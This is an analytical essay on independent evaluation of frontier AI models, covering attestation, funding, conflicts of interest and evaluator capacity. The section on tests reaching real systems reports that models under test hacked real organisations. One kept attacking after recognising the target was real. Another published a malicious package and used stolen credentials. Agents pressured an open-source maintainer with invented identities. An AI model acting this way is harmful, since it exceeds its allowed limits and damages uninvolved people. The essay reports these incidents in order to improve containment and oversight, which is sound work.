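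This check is stricter than comparing the two models' answers. If a substituted model behaved differently on one prompt in 10,000, a comparison on 1,000 random prompts would miss the difference about 90% of the time. A fingerprint of the weights changes if even one of them does. But developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, which also changes the fingerprint. The evaluator would then have to test the compressed version or find another way to show that the compression was harmless.

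In the Gemini trial, the attestation covered the test enclave but not the servers that customers use. Fully checking that customers get the same model that was tested would require enclaves for the public service too, and a frontier model would need them across many machines.

### When models under test reached real systems

Enclaves and clean teams protect developers and evaluators from each other. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that tests could also harm uninvolved people.

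After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved a test environment supplied by Irregular. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the model could reach the internet.

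- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation.
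- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic trained the models, so it has an interest in that explanation. The explanation is least convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that it had reached a real system.

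This was the reverse of evaluation awareness. The models had been told in their instructions that everything was simulated, and they then mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse.

OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents in Irregular's environment, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosed incidents to one underlying issue in a single scenario, for which its engineers unknowingly chose a company name matching a real domain. This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents.

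It is also unclear whether the open connection was an accident. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally, but a source told Axios that the environment had access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If the source is right, correcting one setting won't be enough, because other developers and evaluators could have the same misunderstanding.

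Anthropic's incidents began in April, but nobody noticed them until late July. They occurred in about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all six runs. Automated monitoring has a different problem, because a hacking test is full of activity that looks like an attack. Irregular adds that the unauthorised actions usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that it typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

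### The UK institute's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, for which the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

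In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped every run within an hour.

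The test's design was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. But the agent sometimes went beyond them even when it had everything it needed. UK AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone, having thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training. UK AISI planned to have METR review the incident.

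### What evaluators have to secure

Evaluators used to be responsible mainly for the secrets that developers shared with them. They now also have to contain models that may be dangerous before anyone has finished measuring what they can do. Anthropic argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system that runs its models. Together, the remedies proposed by Anthropic, Irregular and UK AISI amount to a list of duties:

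- Keep internet access off unless someone can justify it, and check every connection before the test.
- Put the setup in writing, so that the developer and the evaluator have the same understanding of it, and tell the model which systems are off limits.
- Monitor each run as it happens, with the means to stop it.
- Confirm before every run that the model can solve the task as intended and that no real organisation uses the invented names.
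- Agree in advance how to share transcripts and other evidence after an incident.

Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do for them. But UK AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools, and a stored copy of the most common tools would probably have been enough for many tests. Where a task depends on searching for information, evaluators could build a simulated internet, though this would cost more.

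Protecting the evaluator's secrets can also make accidents harder to detect. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing transcripts. A double-blind test would hide those transcripts from the developer, so only the evaluator could notice a problem. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because a model that changed its own test software would alter the fingerprint and halt the machine. That safeguard wouldn't have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environment, where the models used a connection that was already open. An enclave without an outgoing connection could have contained the models, if someone had first confirmed that it had none.

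These precautions take time and skilled staff. An evaluator with two or three days to test a model has little opportunity to check the environment first, and a small non-profit may have nobody whose job is to watch network traffic. Although UK AISI had its own security team, its agents were active for three days before anyone noticed.

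## Evidence on what keeps auditors independent

Even if an enclave protects a developer's secrets, an evaluator may still soften a report to keep a client. Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens in AI. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors, then had others repeat the auditors' measurements.

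### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The scheme's written rules are strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

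Regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently making up part of their data.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Over two years, they studied 473 plants in two industrial regions, randomly assigning 233 to new rules and leaving 240 under the old ones.

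| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, on 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

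Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the study they also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups. At those plants, auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with 55.7% in the re-checks.

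The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors under the old rules placed 73% of plants in a narrow band there, while the re-checks found only 19%. A reading slightly under the limit attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one, and it takes no effort to make up.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when paid from the pool. Better auditors moving to the new scheme therefore can't explain the result.

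Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. That estimate depends heavily on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% roughly halves it. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so when a plant was only slightly over, so an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of punishment.

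Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have weaker evidence about two of the parts: reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise re-check at one of their plants. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take higher pay without doing more work. With re-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because plants could choose the lenient firm. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

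### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for AI from Gujarat is that the same firms reported differently depending on who hired them. Defenders and critics of AI evaluators often argue about the evaluators' motives, and many evaluators are sincerely worried about the technology. The Gujarat result suggests that good motives are not enough to keep evaluators independent when the client can replace them.

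The scheme may need changes before it is used for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, each doing a standard job that took about three days per plant. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and a team that has spent two months learning a developer's systems can't easily be replaced by another. Duflo and colleagues expected this difficulty in other industries and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know the client is expensive.

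Re-checks would also need a different form. Another team can rerun a benchmark on the same checkpoint and compare the scores, but many conclusions about AI are judgements that no measurement can confirm, such as METR's view that a model probably cannot fully automate AI research. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that suits these judgements better, in which whoever employs the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Researchers already do this with planted faults. An overseer could occasionally include a model with a known fault in an evaluator's real work without telling the evaluator, provided the developer cooperated and nobody acted on the result.

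The effect on emissions depended on a regulator that could close a factory. Accurate reports about AI models may change much less where the developer decides what to do with them. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, as the pollution auditors did. Pressure on AI evaluators is more likely to affect what they agree to examine and how strongly they word their doubts. These effects are harder to detect by repeating the measurements than invented results are.

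### Enron, Wirecard and Boeing

Three well-known failures each show a different way for an examiner to lose independence.

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. An auditor that sells a client other services risks losing that income as well as the audit fee if it writes an unfavorable report. This is the usual objection to Anthropic's choice of Accenture, with which it already had a joint business.

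The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. According to press reports at the time, EY had relied for part of that period on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. AI evaluators run the same risk whenever they accept a company's own test scores or its list of incidents.

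The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Congressional investigators later cited an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Embedded AI evaluators aren't employees of the developer, but they may be exposed to cultural capture, which is a milder influence.

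### An overseer for the auditors

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB, a private non-profit corporation, decides who may audit companies listed in the United States, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also limited the other services an auditor may sell to a client. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but a committee of the company's board now chooses them instead of the managers. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for requiring companies to rotate audit firms, but Congress did not adopt this.

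Under the Act, the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits, often risky ones, and read the files to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. For its 2022 inspections, PCAOB staff reported that the evidence was insufficient in about 40% of the audits they examined. Because inspectors favor risky audits, this rate doesn't apply to audits in general, and the accounts themselves may have been correct. Still, the finding shows that auditors can often sign opinions after doing too little work, even in a profession with detailed rules and a long history.

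Studies of the inspections are mostly favourable. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments blocked them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Inspections were not assigned at random in either study, unlike the auditors in Duflo and colleagues' experiment, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the effect.

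Re-checking audits works only if the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones will be checked, and the overseer has not always kept this secret. The accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which allowed it to improve those files beforehand. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

AI evaluators have no such overseer yet, although Brundage and colleagues have proposed one. Its inspectors would need the raw transcripts as well as the evaluator's report, because average scores can hide a saboteur, as they did in Anthropic's sabotage exercise.

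### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Most AI evaluators work under contracts with the companies they test, as the California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges the market rate. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applies in each public report.

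Both organisations refuse any payment that depends on the result. Apollo also turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular conclusion, but the company still decides whether to hire the evaluator again. In Gujarat, too, a plant could get convenient readings without bribing anyone, by hiring a firm known for providing them.

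Accountants try to limit an auditor's dependence on any one client. British rules generally stop a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10% of the firm's fee income, and the limit for other clients is 15%. Frontier AI has too few developers for an evaluator to meet such limits easily. If an evaluator's income came equally from five developers, each would supply 20% of it. To bring each share down to 10%, the evaluator would have to earn half its income elsewhere. Even a 15% limit would require it to earn a quarter elsewhere.

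A large consulting company could easily pass the same test, because an AI contract would be a tiny part of its business. Arthur Andersen could have passed it too. The $52 million Enron paid was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office that did the work. A revenue limit for AI evaluators would therefore have to apply to the team or office as well as the whole organisation, and count revenue from consulting and joint ventures as well as evaluation fees.

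An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided, since no uniform rules govern it. A developer that dislikes a report can give its next model to another evaluator without explaining why. Many evaluators would find losing access worse than losing a fee, because an evaluator that hasn't seen the latest models gets little attention.

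### Shares, jobs and donors

People who can test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that these testers may still hold a former employer's shares, which they usually can't sell for some time. A harsh report could cost them money, especially if the company is about to go public. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This seems the least an evaluator should do, but it doesn't cover a founder or manager who takes no part in the tests but decides which projects the organisation accepts.

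The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, also has rules on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers them full of loopholes. He illustrates this with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

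Bak-Coleman lists several gaps in the standard that such a family could use:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- Donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.
- The standard can't prevent a developer from using future access as leverage.

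Each of the gaps in this example could plausibly occur in a small field, although the example as a whole is a caricature and an evaluator can follow stricter rules than the minimum. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the ties among the Forum's twelve members. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic funder.

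Ties of this kind don't show that anyone has altered a finding, and METR has published several results that must have been unwelcome to its hosts. But agreement between two evaluators is a weaker safeguard if they share advisers and funders.

Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would be impractical and undesirable, and that even a waiting period before changing jobs would make recruitment harder. They prefer conflicts of interest to be disclosed and managed in proportion to their seriousness. An organisation could ban pending job offers from the tested company outright with little downside, because an evaluator who wants to consider one can leave the project first.

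### AEF-1, the Forum's letter and the companies' terms

Six days after the pledges of September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several organisations that would embed evaluators and so stand to benefit from good terms. The letter sets conditions for work inside companies, while the AEF-1 standard covers evaluations generally. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

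OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate with each assessor separately, so the last two columns of this table describe the terms of particular agreements. A dash means the public descriptions discussed here do not cover the point.

| | The Forum's letter | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No reward that depends on findings; no other significant business with the developer | No funding that depends on findings; funding disclosed | – | Pays Accenture, its partner in a joint business |
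| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess the same risks | Asks for versions without safeguards; reports when access was too limited | Agreed models, data and staff | METR has access like an employee's, with exceptions |
| Publication | Redaction for a limited time and for listed reasons only | Developer may point out confidential business information, but may not hide bad results | Transluce may not publish results on models used only internally | Evaluators in the lowest tier need permission |
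| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | – | Transluce can go to a board committee | – |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and from loss of funding | – | – | – |

Neither company fully meets the letter's conditions, though they fall short in different ways. Anthropic's arrangement with METR nearly meets the condition on access. The letter allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture. Anthropic's contract with Accenture conflicts with the condition on other business if the joint venture counts as significant. OpenAI chose assessors without such obvious commercial ties but gave them narrower access and kept more control over what they may publish.

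AEF-1 sets weaker conditions than the letter in some respects, which is reasonable for a standard that also has to cover a two-week test through an API. The signatories present AEF-1 as one example of how to write such conditions down, and say that far more work is necessary. Nobody enforces either document, so a developer that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted them.

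### Who may cut the report

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does, because it might reveal a trade secret or explain how to get past a safeguard. The signatories would let a developer ask for cuts to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, but not to avoid embarrassment.

The five categories are still broad. Almost any detail of how a model behaves during training could count as intellectual property, and the letter names no one to settle disagreements. OpenAI's right to block confidential conclusions in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol did no visible harm, but it could have if the most important finding had come from a confidential document.

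When SecureBio redacts material, it states whether the omission affects the conclusions. Readers might not learn what was wrong, but they would at least learn that something important was missing. An agreement that forbids even this statement lets the developer block unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's, so that if the company quotes a favourable sentence, readers can check the rest.

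Financial auditors have a stronger version of the same tool. If a client withholds important evidence, the auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one. A listed company can't simply ignore either outcome, because investors and lenders expect a clean opinion. Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 had no comparable effect.

### Retaliation against evaluators

The letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Charnock and colleagues discuss a legal safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue an evaluator who used agreed methods and stayed within the authorised scope. The scope condition also protects the developer, because an evaluator who goes outside it loses the protection. Negotiating a safe harbour would make agreements slower and more expensive.

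A lawsuit is the least likely form of retaliation, since it would attract attention. A developer can more easily let the auditor's contract lapse or send it the next model late. US law addresses a similar problem in finance by letting listed companies change auditors but requiring them to publicly disclose the change and any recent disagreements. The company must file this notice within days, and the former auditor says in a letter whether it accepts the company's account.

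AI developers could adopt such a rule without a law. They would announce when an evaluator that had tested their previous model would not test the next one, and let the evaluator respond. This would make it harder to drop an evaluator quietly, though it wouldn't guarantee evaluators access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators also need protection. The letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but its condition on retaliation covers only the evaluators. Less than two weeks after its publication, a dispute at OpenAI exposed this gap.

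On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

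Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR reporting carried in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

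Balesni gave a similar account. He said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies ever leaking any and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang warned that colleagues who work closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. The company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

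Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees can't prove what someone said in a meeting. The accounts also overlap more than the tone of the dispute suggests. An employee whose job is to inform outside investigators and the company he works for could sincerely disagree about whether he stayed within his role or went too far.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and said that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the episode as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors it announced in November. But those agreements restrict conversations with staff,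 which suggests that the episode made OpenAI more cautious or that it had wanted such limits all along.

Whoever was right, other employees who watched three colleagues leave may give an evaluator minimal answers or refer questions to a manager. Clearer rules would help both sides. The company could list in writing what staff may share with a named evaluator and protect anyone who stays within the list. It could also let someone outside the chain of command review dismissals that concern such contacts. Employees could then answer an evaluator's questions about a failed safeguard without having to guess whether they might be punished for answering.

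### Other ways to pay

Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited party hires the auditor. People who want to change this for AI therefore have few examples to follow. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate questions. The distinction matters because a fund could collect fees from every developer and still let each one choose the evaluator it prefers.

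Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both choose and pay evaluators. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Even the lower figure could buy several audits at AAL-2, based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set conditions for evaluators and rotate those who work with a single company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

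A fund of this kind would reproduce the Gujarat scheme's neutral choice of auditor and central payment, but it would also need to re-check evaluators' work, because otherwise they would have little reason to look hard for problems. It would also need to stop members from leaving when they dislike a report. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, bring the first contributors together. That might be the fastest way to start, but an industry that can stop paying keeps some influence over the fund. The PCAOB avoids this problem by charging a compulsory fee, which requires a law.

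Governments can fund evaluators from taxes, as Britain does. The evaluator then does not depend on the developer for money, but it is exposed to politics. UK AISI lost access to new models in September 2026 because of a request from the US government, and no change in its funding would have prevented that.

Charitable donors have funded much of the field so far. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small for a larger system. Relying on donors also moves the conflict of interest to them. A donor with shares in one developer could lose money from a harsh report on that company and gain from a harsh report on its rival. Bak-Coleman's complaint about undisclosed stakes therefore deserves an answer. Evaluators could publish their major donors' holdings in AI companies, or decline money from donors who won't disclose them.

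The people who rely on an audit could pay for it themselves. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake, which suggests that its fees influenced its ratings. Hospitals and banks that buy AI models could similarly hire an evaluator together. But once the report is public, every other buyer can read it for free, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Also, many of the people at risk from a catastrophic failure aren't customers.

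Insurers are better placed to recover the cost, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜVs, grew out of a group of entrepreneurs who organised inspections and insurance for steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that AI insurers could lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments. They admit that this is harder when one failure could cause losses around the world at once, and that it depends on laws that make developers liable for harm. An insurer would also care mainly about the losses it has agreed to cover.

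None of these methods gives evaluators the right to access what they evaluate. In Gujarat, a plant that refused an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, yet about 30% of plants in both groups still filed no report in the first year. A pooled fund for AI evaluators would leave developers in control of the models unless its members promised equal access to any evaluator the fund selected.

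Developers could test whether the way evaluators are selected matters without reorganising the market. For each new model, the company would pick one evaluator from an agreed list and an independent body would draw another at random. Both would get the same access and time, and outside readers who didn't know which was which would judge whose report was more critical. If the selection method made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of the randomly drawn evaluator writing the more critical report in at least 10 of 12 comparisons. Twelve comparisons across the main developers might take a year. The evaluators would also know they were part of a trial, which could make both more careful than usual.

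## How many qualified auditors there are and how many are needed

Choosing an evaluator at random makes sense only if several organisations are able to do the work, and nobody knows how many are. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for at least quarterly public reports on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. Without such reports, the best evidence comes from press interviews, tax records and job adverts.

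### The size of the main evaluators

In the table below, the figures for METR and Vals AI come from CNBC, and those for AVERI come from Kahn. The British figures come from UK AISI's 2025 description of itself. The American figure appears without explanation in the summary of a podcast, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. A dash means these sources give no figure. The table has no comparable figures for Transluce or SecureBio.

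| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time (October 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
| Vals AI | About 30, up from eight earlier in 2026 | $40 million funding round |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, towards $13 million for two years |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| CAISI | – | $10 million, period unstated |
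| Apollo Research | At least six, its team at OpenAI | – |

METR, Vals AI and UK AISI together employ around 200 people, but many of them write software, do research or run the organisations. AVERI's staff don't conduct audits.

Looser definitions produce much larger counts. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government estimated that 524 firms in the UK, with about 12,500 employees, sold AI assurance (services that check whether an AI system deserves trust). Only 84 of the firms specialised in it. Much AI assurance work concerns ordinary business software, and someone who can check a hiring tool for bias can't necessarily tell whether a frontier model is deliberately underperforming on a virology test.

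### What METR's $71 million means

METR reported $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, and its *Updates* describe $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so these figures don't establish that METR's funding grew fivefold. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work, more than all the contributions in that year's tax filing, so some of that money evidently counted towards later years.

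CNBC says the filing covers 2024, while Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page in a database of non-profits, labels the same $13.6 million as 2025. CNBC is probably right. Impala lists expenses of $8.2 million, and a surplus and net assets of $5.4 million each, so METR seems to have started the year with almost no net assets. That fits 2024, its first full year as an independent organisation.

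If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year. AVERI's budget is roughly $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, the new money would support about 50 people, close to METR's current size. The commitments would therefore make METR secure for a while, but they wouldn't make it several times larger unless the donors paid sooner or gave more.

METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. By October it had added up to 20 more. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised plenty of money.

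METR's output gives some idea of what a staff of this size can do. Its *Updates* list eight reviews or tests of a developer's models, safeguards or risk reports between January and early November 2026, six for Anthropic and two for OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds the Frontier Risk Report, which also covered Google and Meta. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in and continued its research on measuring AI capabilities. Even METR, the best-funded non-profit evaluator, regularly assessed only two developers.

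### An estimate of demand

For illustration, suppose eight developers each make four major releases a year, and six outside evaluators each spend six weeks testing every release. That would take 8 × 4 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 person-weeks a year. If a full-time employee works 46 weeks a year, about 25 people could do it, which is fewer than METR employs.

Permanent teams need far more people. Putting 15 outsiders at each of the eight developers takes 120 people. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

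| Assumption | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25 |
| Each test takes 11 weeks | 46 |
| Evaluators spend half their time building tests and doing research | 50 |
| Each developer makes 12 major releases a year | 75 |
| Four organisations test each release, with six people each | 100 |
| A permanent team of six at each developer, with no separate release tests | 48 |
| A permanent team of 15 at each developer, with no separate release tests | 120 |
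| Four organisations, 11-week tests and half the time spent on preparation | 367 |

Several of these changes are closer to current practice than the starting estimate is. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR took 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. UK AISI spent five months building one simulated network. At least four outside organisations tested GPT-6.2 Astra. But evaluating a small update doesn't take six people six weeks, and one METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

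Of the tests in the table, changing the number of organisations per release makes the largest difference, and that number is a choice. Having four groups test the same model takes four times as much staff time as having one, but it lets readers notice when a single group has missed something. Preparation time is harder to avoid, because evaluators who spend every week of the year testing releases have no time to replace tests that have become too easy for models or that models have learned to cheat on.

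Demand can also rise well above the average. In the starting estimate, fewer than four teams are at work at any one time on average, but if all eight developers prepared a release in the same six weeks, evaluators would need 48 people at once. Evaluators can't test a model before it exists, so they have to employ more people than the average workload requires, turn some work away or rush it.

Even 15 people may be too few for a permanent team. Maurice Chiodo, an experienced auditor, told Krywko that the audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. The number of auditors needed would then depend on how many kinds of specialist a developer has, rather than how many employees. If each company had 25 relevant roles, eight permanent teams would need 200 people.

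Jacob Krell doubted that six METR researchers could audit Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that he would judge the programme by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

### Skills that are hard to find

All of these totals are small for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but the people counted in them aren't interchangeable. If each of the 32 releases in the starting estimate needs one biosecurity specialist for six weeks, just over four specialists could do a year's work, and a developer that hired two of them would take almost half the supply.

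Qualified biology testers are scarce partly because they need to know both how a dangerous experiment works in practice and how to get a model to reveal what it knows about it. The second skill, elicitation, comes mostly from practice with the strongest models, and outsiders often have only days to practise on a new one. The problem in interpretability is that even specialists struggle to read the signals their tools produce. The team in the British sandbagging game, for example, couldn't decide how far to trust its own probes.

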